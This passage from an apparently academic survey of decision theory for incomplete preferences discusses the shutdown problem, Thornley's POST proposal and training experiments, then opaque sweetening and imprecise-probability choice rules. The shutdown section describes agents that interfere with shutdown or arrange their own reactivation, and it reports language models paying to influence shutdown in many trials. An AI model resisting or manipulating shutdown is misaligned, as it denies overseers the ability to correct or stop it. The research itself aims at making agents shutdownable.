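Another reader pressed the point with a choice like the farmer's. The farmer can keep A or swap it for B, which she can then exchange for A-plus. If she sees the whole decision tree, she must make the first swap, although she cannot rank A against B. If B stands for being shut down, and A and A-plus stand for continuing to run, an agent that could arrange to be reactivated on better terms would have a reason to get itself shut down. Petersen replied that A-plus and B are both permissible results, so the agent has no reason to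 favour one over the other. The reader objected that the first step is still mandatory.

Wentworth later restated the question in terms of behaviour. Operators want an agent that will spend resources to get better results while it runs and better results if it is shut down, but never to change whether it is shut down. A standard utility maximiser cannot behave like this, so the agent's behaviour must show a gap in its preferences. Wentworth asks whether that gap remains when the agent avoids dominated plans. This sense of trammelling is the one that matters for shutdown, because operators need to know what the agent will do when it can interfere with shutdown. Petersen's sense concerns which plans the agent may adopt, and knowing that helps operators only if none of those plans includes interference.

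### Preferences only between runs of the same length

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposed a way to rule out such plans, then developed it further in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Suppose it can write a policy memo that scores 6 or 7 in a short run, or 8 or 10 in a long run. It should prefer 7 to 6 and 10 to 8, but choose at random between the short run that scores 7 and the long run that scores 10.

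Outside such simple cases, an agent can usually affect only the probability of each length. Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that POST and some further conditions imply a form of neutrality, which means roughly that the agent never gives anything up to change those probabilities. For example, suppose an AI that is writing a speech has a 60 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40 per cent chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30 per cent, but the effort would lower its scores to 3 and 8. Its expected score would rise from 6 to 6.5, so an agent that maximised its expected score would interfere. A neutral agent compares the options at each length separately, and it does not interfere because 4 is better than 3 and 9 is better than 8.

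This is close to a unanimity test in which each possible length counts as one model. It also gives Thornley an answer to the worry about trammelling, because the neutral agent strictly prefers not to interfere, and trammelling fills gaps in preferences without reversing strict ones.

Whether avoiding bad plans forces preferences to become complete depends on further conditions. One is that an agent that lacks a preference between two outcomes will not give anything up to shift probability between them. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent that breaks this condition to someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. Another condition is that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of complying that is better at some length and worse at none. If resisting improved the agent's results at every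 length, a neutral agent would favour resisting. The paper calls the overall argument somewhat speculative.

Thornley and his co-authors define a lack of preference as choosing at random, whereas Bewley, and Wentworth and Lorell, define it as keeping the status quo. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defends the first definition, mainly because it can be used to prove that the agent will not give anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths, and partly because some choices have no clear status quo.

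### Training the gap into agents

To train this behaviour, Thornley and colleagues put an agent through a series of runs in the same small grid, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. If it collects a coin of value c in run i, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first two runs were long. In the third run, the formula multiplies the reward by 0.9 if the agent chooses the long run again and by about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot take turns between the lengths. The authors prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal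 probability and then collect as much as possible.

Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the main grid, ten agents trained with the new reward averaged 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, while ten agents trained in the ordinary way averaged 0.20 and 0.94. Without the division by m, neutrality still stayed above 0.5 when one length offered up to ten times as much as the other, although an agent that chooses one length about 89 per cent of the time also scores 0.5.

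Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones, using two standard learning algorithms. Networks trained with the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, and 0.74 on usefulness with both algorithms. Those trained with the ordinary reward scored 0 on neutrality, and 0.67 and 0.64 on usefulness. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

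They also retrained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave it 100 chances to influence the person who would shut it down. It did so 47 per cent of the time, against 91 per cent for a model trained with the ordinary reward. This is weak evidence of neutrality, since a model that answered at random would score about the same. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test, with 500 problems like the speech example and two larger models:

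| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Problems where paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The first row comes from a separate set of problems that had no chance events and resembled the training problems. The other two rows are more informative because the models had not trained on problems in which they could pay to change the probability of shutdown. Greater randomness alone would have moved the probability of paying towards 50 per cent, but in both models that probability fell well below 50 per cent. However, these models would still pay roughly a quarter of the time if they sampled their answers from their own probabilities,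 and a fully neutral model would never pay.

Each problem involved a single decision, so the tests do not settle the dispute between Wentworth and Petersen. They disagree about what happens to a gap in an agent's preferences when the agent plans a long series of linked choices.

### How complete are language models' preferences?

Before retraining, Qwen almost always chose the longer run, so ordinary training had not left it with the gap Thornley wants. Broader studies also find that language models are usually decisive. *Utility Engineering* (2025) made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were less often indifferent, their preferences formed fewer cycles, and a utility function with random noise predicted their choices more accurately. The paper treats decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but says it is unclear whether the preferences are coherent or just random.

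*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds near-perfect completeness for most models in choices between portfolios. Its transitivity scores run from 0.957 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 1 for Llama 3.1 (70B) and OpenAI's frontier models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each model and topic predicted an average of 94 per cent of new choices across seven models and four topics.

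These studies use forced choices, which can hide a gap in a model's preferences if the model picks consistently because of the wording or order of the options. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares 20 models on two datasets and finds that more capable models have fewer preference cycles. Without the models that strongly favour one position in the list, the trend weakens on the first dataset and is no longer statistically significant on the second.

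*Incoherent Values?* (2026) comes closer to a sweetening test. It improves or worsens a statement in steps and checks whether a model chooses the better versions more often against 30 other statements. The models were less coherent than *Utility Engineering* had suggested, and reasoning seemed to matter more than size. The paper counts failure as incoherence, but an agent with preferential gaps could also fail, since slightly improving one of two options may not make the agent prefer it to the other. To tell the two apart, a researcher would also have to check that the model reliably prefers the improved version to the original.

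Models are also inconsistent when researchers ask them for prices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asks six models about the same goods in several ways. For each model, it rejects the hypothesis that the answers come from one utility function measured in dollars. Some of the inconsistencies were large enough to change which offer a model preferred.

Random noise does not explain all such inconsistency. If an agent has one ranking plus noise, and usually picks X over Y and Y over Z, it should pick X over Z at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds significant violations of this pattern for every language model and dataset it tests, and several rankings fit the choices better than one. However, a language model can have several rankings without requiring them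 to agree. If it used a different ranking for each decision, it could still end up paying the dealer's fee.

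## Taking a small bonus without knowing which option it comes with

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) introduced a puzzle about an agent that must choose between gambles over two items it cannot rank. A fair coin decides which of two closed boxes holds item A and which holds item B. Someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box in full view. The agent has no preference between A and B, even when one of them comes with a dollar. The puzzle is whether the agent may take the left-hand box. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, because the agent cannot see which item the dollar has sweetened.

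So far, the farmer's preferences have been incomplete because her forecasts disagree. Hare's puzzle is about incompleteness that comes from an agent's values, so suppose she has one forecast and two utility functions, one giving more weight to income and the other to the soil. Under the first function, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. Under the second, A is worth 4 and B is worth 10. Each box holds a voucher for one crop, and the right-hand box also holds a subsidy worth 1 under both functions.

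| | A is on the right | B is on the right | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the right-hand box | A-plus = (11, 5) | B-plus = (5, 11) | (8, 8) |
| Take the left-hand box | B = (4, 10) | A = (10, 4) | (7, 7) |

The right-hand box scores 1 higher on both functions, so she unanimously prefers it. But in each of the two middle columns, she has no preference between the contents of the boxes.

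### Same chances, or no better outcome

The argument for taking the right-hand box is that it offers the same chances of A and B as the left-hand one, plus a dollar. Hare compares the puzzle with a game with one box, where a coin toss has determined whether the box contains A or B. The agent can take the box with or without an extra dollar, and obviously should take the dollar. These two choices offer the same chances of the same prizes as the two boxes in the original puzzle.

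Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* restates another of Hare's arguments, which uses an imaginary third box that holds A-plus whenever the left-hand box holds A, and B-plus whenever it holds B. The third box is better than the left-hand one however the coin lands. It also gives an even chance of A-plus or B-plus, as the right-hand box does, so the agent should be indifferent between the third and right-hand boxes and prefer both to the left-hand one.

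Hare leans towards a rule called prospectism, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on some way of completing the agent's preferences. Every completion ranks A-plus above A and B-plus above B, so at even odds the right-hand box has the higher expected utility on every completion.

The case for permitting the left-hand box is that an agent who could see inside the boxes would have no preference between them, whichever way the coin had landed. Hare considers the argument that the agent may defer to this better-informed self. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits an option if its outcome is no worse than any alternative's in every possible state of the world. Both boxes meet this condition, so Competitiveness permits the agent to take either.

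Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends a similar constraint and argues that it rules out every decision theory then in the literature for agents with sets of functions. She objects that these theories forbid taking the left-hand box even though the agent knows that the other box would bring nothing more valuable. In her view, they require more than a concern for value can justify.

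None of this would defend choosing the left-hand box if the farmer's gap came from her forecasts. A fully informed farmer would then know the weather as well as the contents of the boxes. If A is on the right and the season is wet, the right-hand box brings her 13 and the left-hand box brings her 2. The left-hand box is worse in some states, so Competitiveness does not apply. The right-hand box is still better by 1 under each of her two forecasts, so this dispute matters only for agents whose values conflict.

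### Uneven and unknown odds

Let r be the probability that A is in the right-hand box. The right-hand box then leads by

12r − 5 under the first utility function, and 7 − 12r under the second.

The right-hand box is ahead under both functions only if r is between 5/12 and 7/12, or about 42 and 58 per cent. If r is 0.3, it is 1.4 behind under the first function and 3.4 ahead under the second.

Suppose the farmer doesn't know how the boxes were filled and regards every r from 0.3 to 0.7 as plausible. Each pairing of a probability with a utility function now counts as a model, and the models no longer agree, because she has imprecise beliefs about which box holds the better crop according to each utility function. If she already has the left-hand box, inertia makes her keep it and forgo the subsidy. A subsidy of more than 2.4 would restore agreement.

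Bales and colleagues argue against prospectism with a case where the odds are uneven: A goes into the right-hand box only if a die lands on six. Prospectism then permits taking either box, but in the corresponding game with one box the agent must still take the dollar. They conclude that the intuition about the single box never depended on the odds, so it gives prospectism little support.

The farmer has some leeway because the values of the crops differ by no more than 6 on either of her functions. Prospectism considers every way of completing the agent's preferences, including some on which A is worth vastly more than B plus a dollar, so even slightly uneven odds can break the agreement. A defender of prospectism can reply that this is reasonable. With a single box, the dollar is added to whatever the agent would have received anyway, but with two boxes and uneven odds, the agent must also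 choose between a higher chance of A and a higher chance of B, which its preferences do not settle.

### Is the dollar a decisive reason?

Hare also argues that the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, while the agent knows of no reason to take the left-hand one. Bales and colleagues reply with a story about someone who has lost everything in a fire. A charity tosses a coin to decide what to put in two boxes. If it lands heads, the left-hand box gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop, the right-hand box gets a voucher for a suit shop, and each box also gets a suit. If it lands tails, the charity swaps the vouchers and adds no suits. The right-hand box gets a dollar either way. The person would much rather have the casual voucher and a suit than anything else on offer, and only the left-hand box can contain both, so they should take it. Counting the items separately wrongly favours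 the right-hand box, because the two boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand one has the dollar.

This is a good objection to counting reasons item by item, but it does not affect the argument from equal chances. The charity's boxes offer different combinations of items, and only the left-hand box offers a chance of the best combination. In Hare's case, the combinations are the same except for the dollar.

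Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, defends Hare's argument up to a point. Someone who takes the right-hand box can explain the choice by mentioning the dollar, but someone who takes the left-hand box can't explain it by the chance of getting A, since the other box might have given them A too. Doody also questions whether decision theory must satisfy Schoenfield's constraint. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what it indicates about the world, already violates it in Newcomb's problem.

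Doody describes a case that is harder for prospectism. In a version adapted to the farmer, she can either pay a fee of 0.1 for the right-hand box or roll a die. A one gets her the left-hand box, and any other number gets her the right-hand box for free. Paying is worth 7.9 under both functions and rolling about 7.83, so both unanimity and prospectism require her to pay. But if she rolls, she has a five-in-six chance of getting the same box without the fee, and otherwise she gets a crop that she cannot rank against the one she would have paid for. By her own preferences, rolling can never turn out worse than paying, and it will probably turn out better. Doody thinks this gives her a reason to roll that prospectism ignores.

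A rule that always required the option that is never worse and sometimes better would lead to cycles, however. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give an example with three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A-plus | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A-plus | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A-plus |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in the first state and unranked against it in the others. In the same way, gamble 2 beats gamble 3, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. All three offer the same chances of the same prizes.

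Doody accepts only that the agent may roll the die. But a theory that permits this and still requires the right-hand box in Hare's case has the odd consequence that adding a less attractive bonus to a box can make it easier to justify taking that box. Suppose the right-hand box contains $2, and the agent can add to the left-hand box either $1 or a lottery ticket with a tiny chance of winning a million. The agent prefers the dollar to the ticket. With the dollar, the left-hand box can never turn out better than the right-hand one, so the agent must take the right-hand box. With the ticket, the left-hand box might turn out better, so the agent may take it. Doody is not optimistic that any general theory avoids serious drawbacks, and Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops an impossibility result for decision theories of this kind.

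### Arguing from the chances alone

One can defend taking the right-hand box without calculating expected utilities. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and a higher chance for some outcome. For example, an even chance of $4 or $2 dominates an even chance of $3 or $1, whichever sides of the coin the prizes are on. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, Bader (2017) argues that agents should follow this principle even when they cannot compare some outcomes. The principle requires them to take the right-hand box at even odds. Lederman reports that Schoenfield accused her opponents of an "expected-value fetish", and thinks Bader's argument answers the charge because the principle does not mention expected value.

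Stochastic dominance rules out fewer choices than the farmer's two functions do. If A has a 45 per cent chance of being in the right-hand box, the left-hand box offers a higher chance of something at least as good as A, so neither box dominates. Both of her functions still rank the right-hand box higher, by 0.4 and 1.6.

Francis and Gustafsson also reject the argument from full information. Suppose an agent is offered two bets on a coin toss, one paying A-plus on heads and A on tails, and the other the reverse. Before the toss, the agent should be indifferent between them, even though it knows that it will prefer one, and so not be indifferent, once it is fully informed. An agent therefore should not always adopt an attitude just because it knows it will have that attitude later. Those who want to defer to the fully informed self in Hare's case must explain why a lack of preference is different.

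To support the right-hand box directly, Francis and Gustafsson call an agent coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if it does not mind which one it gets on heads and which on tails. They assume transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which allows an agent to ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. Suppose the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z. Start with a gamble that pays X, Z and Y in three equally likely states, and exchange two prizes at a time:

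X, Z, Y → Y, Z, X → Z, Y, X → Z, X, Y.

Each step swaps either X with Y or Y with Z and leaves the other prize where it was, so the agent is indifferent throughout. The first and last gambles differ only in that X and Z have switched places, so the agent must also be coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

Let X be an apple, Z an orange and Y poison. The poison is worse than either fruit in every respect the agent cares about, so incomparability gives the agent no reason to mind which side of the coin brings the poison. The agent is therefore coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even if it cannot rank them. Likewise, in Hare's case, the agent should not mind if A and B swap places. The right-hand box is what the left-hand box would be after that swap, plus a dollar.

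A critic might say that the premise about poison assumes most of the conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson reply that anyone who rejects the premise must give up almost all reasoning about chances, even where the outcomes are easy to compare. Their argument is conditional on incomplete preferences being rational, which they doubt.

### A gamble that beats an option although neither prize does

Lederman agrees that the agent must take the right-hand box, but finds a different problem. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks, values each extra one as much as the last, and is neutral about risk. She would not prefer either of two exchanges to keeping what she has: giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, or giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. In the Hard Game, a fair coin decides which exchange she makes, so on average she gains one marble and one matchstick.

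The independence axiom requires her to prefer the game:

1. A coin flip to win or lose four matchsticks averages zero, so Mira is indifferent between it and what she has. The same is true of a flip to win or lose four marbles.
2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a four-sided die that gives each of these four results an equal chance.
3. Improve the die so that she gains four marbles whenever she loses four matchsticks, and four matchsticks whenever she loses four marbles. She prefers the improved die to what she has.
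4. Two faces now bring four marbles and cost either no matchsticks or four, which averages two. The other two bring four matchsticks and cost an average of two marbles. Replacing each pair with its average gives the Hard Game, so she must prefer that too.

This violates what Lederman calls Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible prize of the first to at least one possible prize of the second. Mira does not prefer either prize in the Hard Game to what she has. The principle does not forbid taking the right-hand box in Hare's case, because the agent prefers A-plus to A, even though those prizes never occur on the same side of the coin.

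In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proves that the conflict also arises for agents who dislike risk or who value each extra item less than the last. Lederman explores a theory that gives up independence and values a gamble at its average only when the agent can rank all its prizes. This theory is consistent with both stochastic dominance and Negative Dominance, but Lederman is not sure it is correct.

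An agent with unanimous preferences satisfies independence, so it must give up Negative Dominance. The farmer already violates it, since she prefers a coin flip between the crops to a rent of 5 but prefers neither crop to that rent. Francis and Gustafsson think such preferences make sense. They compare a job paying $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the certain job is better on both pay and holiday. Someone can reasonably prefer that job to the gamble even if they cannot rank it against either of the gamble's two packages.

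Lederman also argues against Competitiveness. In one game, Mira loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. On average, she breaks even in the first game and gains one marble in the second, so she should prefer the second. But whichever way the coin lands, she doesn't prefer the second game's result to the first's, so Competitiveness permits her to play the first.

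### Opening the box

The farmer who takes the right-hand box knows that she will have no preference once she looks. Suppose that after she opens both boxes, she may exchange hers for the other. Before looking, she can compare four policies:

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Always keep the right-hand box | (8, 8) |
| Exchange only if it holds B-plus | (10.5, 4.5) |
| Exchange only if it holds A-plus | (4.5, 10.5) |
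| Always exchange | (7, 7) |

Always exchanging is the only dominated policy, because it gives her the left-hand box's contents without the subsidy. But neither exchange goes against her preferences when she makes it.

Under inertia, she keeps the right-hand box if she already has it. If she starts with the left-hand box and can exchange it without looking, she does so and expects 8. If she must look first, she refuses to exchange no matter what she finds, and expects only 7. She would pay up to 1 to keep the boxes closed, because looking makes the two functions disagree about the exchange. She can avoid this loss by committing in advance to exchange no matter what she sees. Both functions approve that plan, although one or the other would veto each step, as with Elga's bets.

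Deferring to her informed self also works badly if she plays often. Suppose she plays 100 times and her gains add up. Always taking the right-hand box turns out better under both functions if A is on the right 42 to 58 times, which has a probability of about 91 per cent. Over 1,000 rounds, a better result under both functions is almost certain. So she can have no preference about the result of any single round and still probably prefer the total from taking the subsidy every time.

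### The holiday puzzle

In a related puzzle from the philosopher Brian Hedden, the agent decides where the bonus goes. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, describes a traveller who cannot rank a safari against a scuba diving holiday, even with $50 added to either. On Monday she puts $50 in the box with the safari tickets or the box with the scuba tickets. On Tuesday she chooses a box. If she puts the money with the safari and then takes the scuba holiday, she misses out on $50 she could have had. The decision tree has the same shape as Hammond's, with bonuses in place of fees.

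Bradley imagines the traveller as several "avatars", each with a complete ranking that fits her preferences. On Monday they all agree that she should not end up with a holiday without the money. But one of them ranks scuba with the money first, plain scuba second, the safari with the money third and the plain safari last. Once the money is in the safari box, this avatar can no longer get its favourite, so it recommends plain scuba. The avatars then no longer all agree, even though none of them has changed its ranking.

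Three plausible claims conflict here:

- preferences can be incomplete;
- an agent may choose any option if it prefers no other available option;
- the traveller must not take the box without the money.

Bradley rejects the second claim. When an agent's preferences do not settle a choice, it still has to pick an option. Bradley holds that any way of picking will do if the agent values the options equally, but that some ways are more rational than others if it cannot rank them. The rational way is to stay consistent with earlier choices. By putting the money in the safari box, the traveller commits herself to picking that box, much as someone who asserts a claim is committed to its logical consequences, even those they have not thought of. She is committed even if she made no plan on Monday and did not know she would face a choice on Tuesday.

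Like the memory rule, this commitment settles only choices that her preferences leave open. Bradley explains why she should honour it on Tuesday by comparing it to a policy of regular exercise, which is worth having even if no single session matters much. Bradley also claims that the view respects decision-tree separability, as long as that principle applies to choices based on preferences and not to picking. Gustafsson could reject this distinction, since the rational pick on Tuesday still depends on what she did on Monday. Bradley leaves open whether the consistent pick is obligatory or only recommended. If it is only recommended, taking plain scuba may not be irrational.

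Bradley's rule, like the memory rule, gives less guidance when chance is involved. If the farmer takes the right-hand box and finds A-plus, keeping it and exchanging it for B are each part of an undominated policy, so she has to choose a policy before she looks.

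## Three rules for choosing with a set of models, tested over time

Unanimous preference compares options two at a time. To choose from a menu, an agent also needs a rule for cases where its models disagree. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several such rules, and most of the debate is about three of them. All three reduce to expected utility when there is only one model, but they behave very differently over a series of choices.

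### What each rule permits

Gamma-maximin picks the option whose lowest expected value across the models is highest. It is the maximin rule from the replies to Elga, and is named after a common symbol for the set of models.

E-admissibility permits an option o if it is best under at least one model, so that for some p in P

E_p[u(o)] ≥ E_p[u(o′)] for every available o′.

Maximality permits o unless a single alternative beats it under every model, so that there is no available o′ with

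E_p[u(o′)] > E_p[u(o)] for every p in P.

With two options, E-admissibility and maximality give the same answer. With three, they can differ, because o can be worse than some option under each model without being worse than the same option under all of them. Suppose the farmer can choose among three contracts and also counts every mixture of her two forecasts as a model.

| Contract | Model 1 | Model 2 | Even mixture | Lowest value |
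|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If a mixture gives weight w to the first model, X is worth 10w and Y is worth 10(1 − w). The better of the two is always worth at least 5, and Z is worth only 4, so Z is never best and E-admissibility rejects it. X is worth less than Z if w is below 0.4, and Y is worth less than Z if w is above 0.6, so neither beats Z under every model and maximality permits Z. Gamma-maximin picks Z because its lowest value is 4, while the lowest value of both X and Y is 0.

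Adding mixtures of the models to the set can change which options are E-admissible. If Z were worth 6, it would be best for mixtures with w between 0.4 and 0.6, but not under either of the original models. Adding mixtures never changes the results of the other two rules.

If the farmer can flip a coin between X and Y, she has an option worth 5 under every model, and maximality rejects Z as well. Randomising usually makes the two rules agree, but in 2003 Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues showed that comparing options in pairs can still fail to reject an option that is best under no model if the set of models excludes its boundary. Suppose a forecaster is sure only that the chance of rain is above 50 per cent, and she earns less the further her stated figure is from the true chance. Stating 50 per cent is not best under any of her models, but no other figure beats it under all of them. For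 example, 51 is further off than 50 if the true chance is 50.4.

Seamus Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* collects properties that can distinguish such rules. The contracts show why the choice between maximality and E-admissibility matters. A farmer who gives up Z has to take X or Y, and neither is better than Z under all her models. But she knows that Z is not the best contract, whatever the chance of a wet season.

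Gamma-maximin never picks an option if another has a higher value under every model, because the other option would also have a higher minimum value. In a single choice, it therefore picks only options that maximality permits. This no longer holds when the agent carries out a plan in stages.

### Ellsberg's urn as a decision tree

*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) turns bets on Ellsberg's urn into a decision tree. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball without showing it. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent learns that it is not yellow, bets on red or black, and wins 1 if the bet is right.

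Let b be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The agent updates each model by Bayes' rule.

| | Chance of winning, before the draw | Chance of winning, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1 − b, at worst 1/3 | 1/(1 + 3b), at worst 1/3 |
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 3b/(1 + 3b), at worst 0 |

Before the draw, gamma-maximin favours the plan to bet on black, because that plan wins on black or yellow and exactly 60 balls are one or the other. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the yellow balls no longer make up for a possible lack of black ones. Black might have no chance, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red, even though it knew from the start that it might hear "not yellow".

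If a yellow ball paid nothing, the agent would plan to bet on red and then do so. The prize for yellow therefore affects the agent's plan but not its later choice.

Siniscalchi's tree also has a safe option at the start, which pays 1/2 if the ball is red or black and 1 if it is yellow. Its lowest expected value is 1/2. A naive agent rejects it for the plan to bet on black, whose lowest expected value is 2/3, but later switches to red. The plan it ends up carrying out had a lowest expected value of only 1/3 at the start. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch and takes the safe option, but would pay up to 1/6 to commit in advance to betting on black. A resolute agent sticks to the 2/3 plan, but has to bet on black when it would choose red under its own rule.

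Siniscalchi shows that what a sophisticated agent expects to do can be inferred from its initial preferences over whole decision trees. This makes it unnecessary to describe the agent as a series of selves playing a game against one another, as economists often do. For example, if the agent would rather commit to black than to red, but values having the choice later no more than being committed to red, it must expect to choose red.

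Unanimous preference does not reverse in this tree. Before the draw, betting on red is better than betting on black if 1 − b is more than 2/3, that is, if b is less than 1/3. After "not yellow", red is better if 1/(1 + 3b) is more than 3b/(1 + 3b), which is again true if b is less than 1/3. The same bet is therefore better at both points under any given model. Which bet is better differs between models, so there is a gap both before and after the draw, and the agent can carry out either plan without acting against a preference.

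Gamma-maximin reverses its preference because the model that gives the lowest value changes. It ranks red lower before the draw because all 60 unknown balls might be black, and ranks black lower afterwards because it is possible that none of them are.

### Seidenfeld's contrast and Levi's second test

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld compared gamma-maximin with E-admissibility. Gamma-maximin ranks all options but violates independence, whereas E-admissibility satisfies independence but does not rank them. Seidenfeld argued that sequential choices count against gamma-maximin, which can even lead an agent to pay to avoid free information. E-admissibility does not force the reversal in the urn, because a plan that is best under some model at the start is still best under that model after a Bayesian update.

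Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility in the 1970s, called probabilities "imprecise" if the agent has a definite probability that it cannot identify, and "indeterminate" if it has no such probability. He took the set of models to represent indeterminate probabilities. When several options are E-admissible, Levi allowed the agent to choose among them by security, which means picking the option with the best worst case. This rule explains the popular bets on Ellsberg's urn, because each is best under some composition of the urn and has a better worst case than its alternative.

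The order of the two tests matters. Suppose security means the lowest expected value. If the farmer can choose only between X and Z, both are E-admissible, and the security test selects Z. If Y is also available, Z is no longer E-admissible, so she takes X or Y. Adding Y has made X acceptable, although she does not have to choose Y.

*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring 2009) defends this kind of dependence on the menu. Nehring argues that a rational agent facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices, and that such choices legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Insisting on consistency anyway results in ambiguity aversion, which Nehring calls only "semi-rational".

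Dependence on the menu causes trouble in a decision tree, however. Suppose the farmer must first take Y or give it up for a choice between X and Z. If she compares all three outcomes at the start, Levi's two tests allow X and Y but rule out Z. If she works backwards, she predicts that she would choose Z over X, so her first choice is between Y and Z. Both are E-admissible, and the security test selects Z.

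### Working backwards with whole plans

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, work out which rules avoid this mismatch. Their procedure starts at the last choice points, deletes the continuations that the rule rejects, and carries the rest back as partial plans. At each earlier point it combines these plans and applies the rule again. They prove that the procedure finds the same plans as a comparison of all plans at once, in every tree, if and only if the rule meets four conditions:

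- deleting rejected options does not change which of the others are acceptable;
- a rejected option stays rejected when more options become available;
- if two plans differ only in what they do after some event, and the rule accepts one of them overall, the rule also accepts its continuation after that event;
- two options that give the same results in every state still possible are both acceptable or both unacceptable, at least in the cases that arise within an accepted plan.

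More precisely, the third condition applies to any number of plans that differ only after the event. Maximality and E-admissibility satisfy all four conditions. Gamma-maximin violates the third because it selects betting on black as the best plan but does not select that bet after "not yellow". Levi's combination of tests violates the second because Y makes X acceptable again.

The result is useful for computation because an agent can discard bad continuations early instead of listing every plan. But it does not mean the agent can safely decide each step when it gets there. The dealer's two swaps go from A = (10, 4) to B = (4, 10) and then to A-minus = (9, 3). Working backwards, the farmer keeps both B and A-minus on her list at the second square. At the first square she adds A, which lets her eliminate A-minus. The remaining plans are to keep A or to swap once and keep B.

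If she records only which moves are permitted, she loses this information. Each swap is permitted at its own square, so she can make both and end with A-minus. Huntley and Troffaes use a tree of the same shape to examine a simpler rule, which rejects an option only if another is better whatever happens. They show that this rule lacks subtree perfectness, the property that part of a tree has the same solution whether one solves it alone or within the whole tree. Maximality and E-admissibility lack it too. Under both rules, the continuations of an acceptable plan are acceptable, but a continuation can be acceptable even if no acceptable plan includes it.

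An agent that chooses locally can end up with an option that every model ranks below its starting point, because permissibility is not transitive. When there are two options, E-admissibility and maximality permit one if at least one model ranks it at least as high as the other. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) contrasts this "for-some" comparison, which is complete but not transitive, with Bewley's "for-all" comparison, which is transitive but incomplete. Under the for-some comparison, B is acceptable next to A, and A-minus is acceptable next to B, but A-minus is not acceptable next to A. An agent that applies this comparison one step at a time can therefore move from A to B and then to A-minus.

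Chance events cause the same problem without swaps, as in the example of the weather report that was right only 60 per cent of the time. Either crop was permitted after either report, but the plan of always planting the crop that did not suit the report was dominated.

Huntley and Troffaes consider subtree perfectness desirable. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012) points out a practical advantage, which is that an agent surprised partway through a problem needs to consider only what remains. But subtree perfectness requires a complete ranking of options. For agents with incomplete preferences, Huntley and Troffaes mention a method of Seidenfeld's that treats a square with several permitted options as a chance event about which the agent knows nothing. In the dealer's tree, this method still permits the first swap, because swapping is better under the second forecast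 if she would go on to keep B. Adding Levi's security test would make her refuse, since swapping could leave her with a value as low as 3 and A is worth at least 4.

### The case for gamma-maximin

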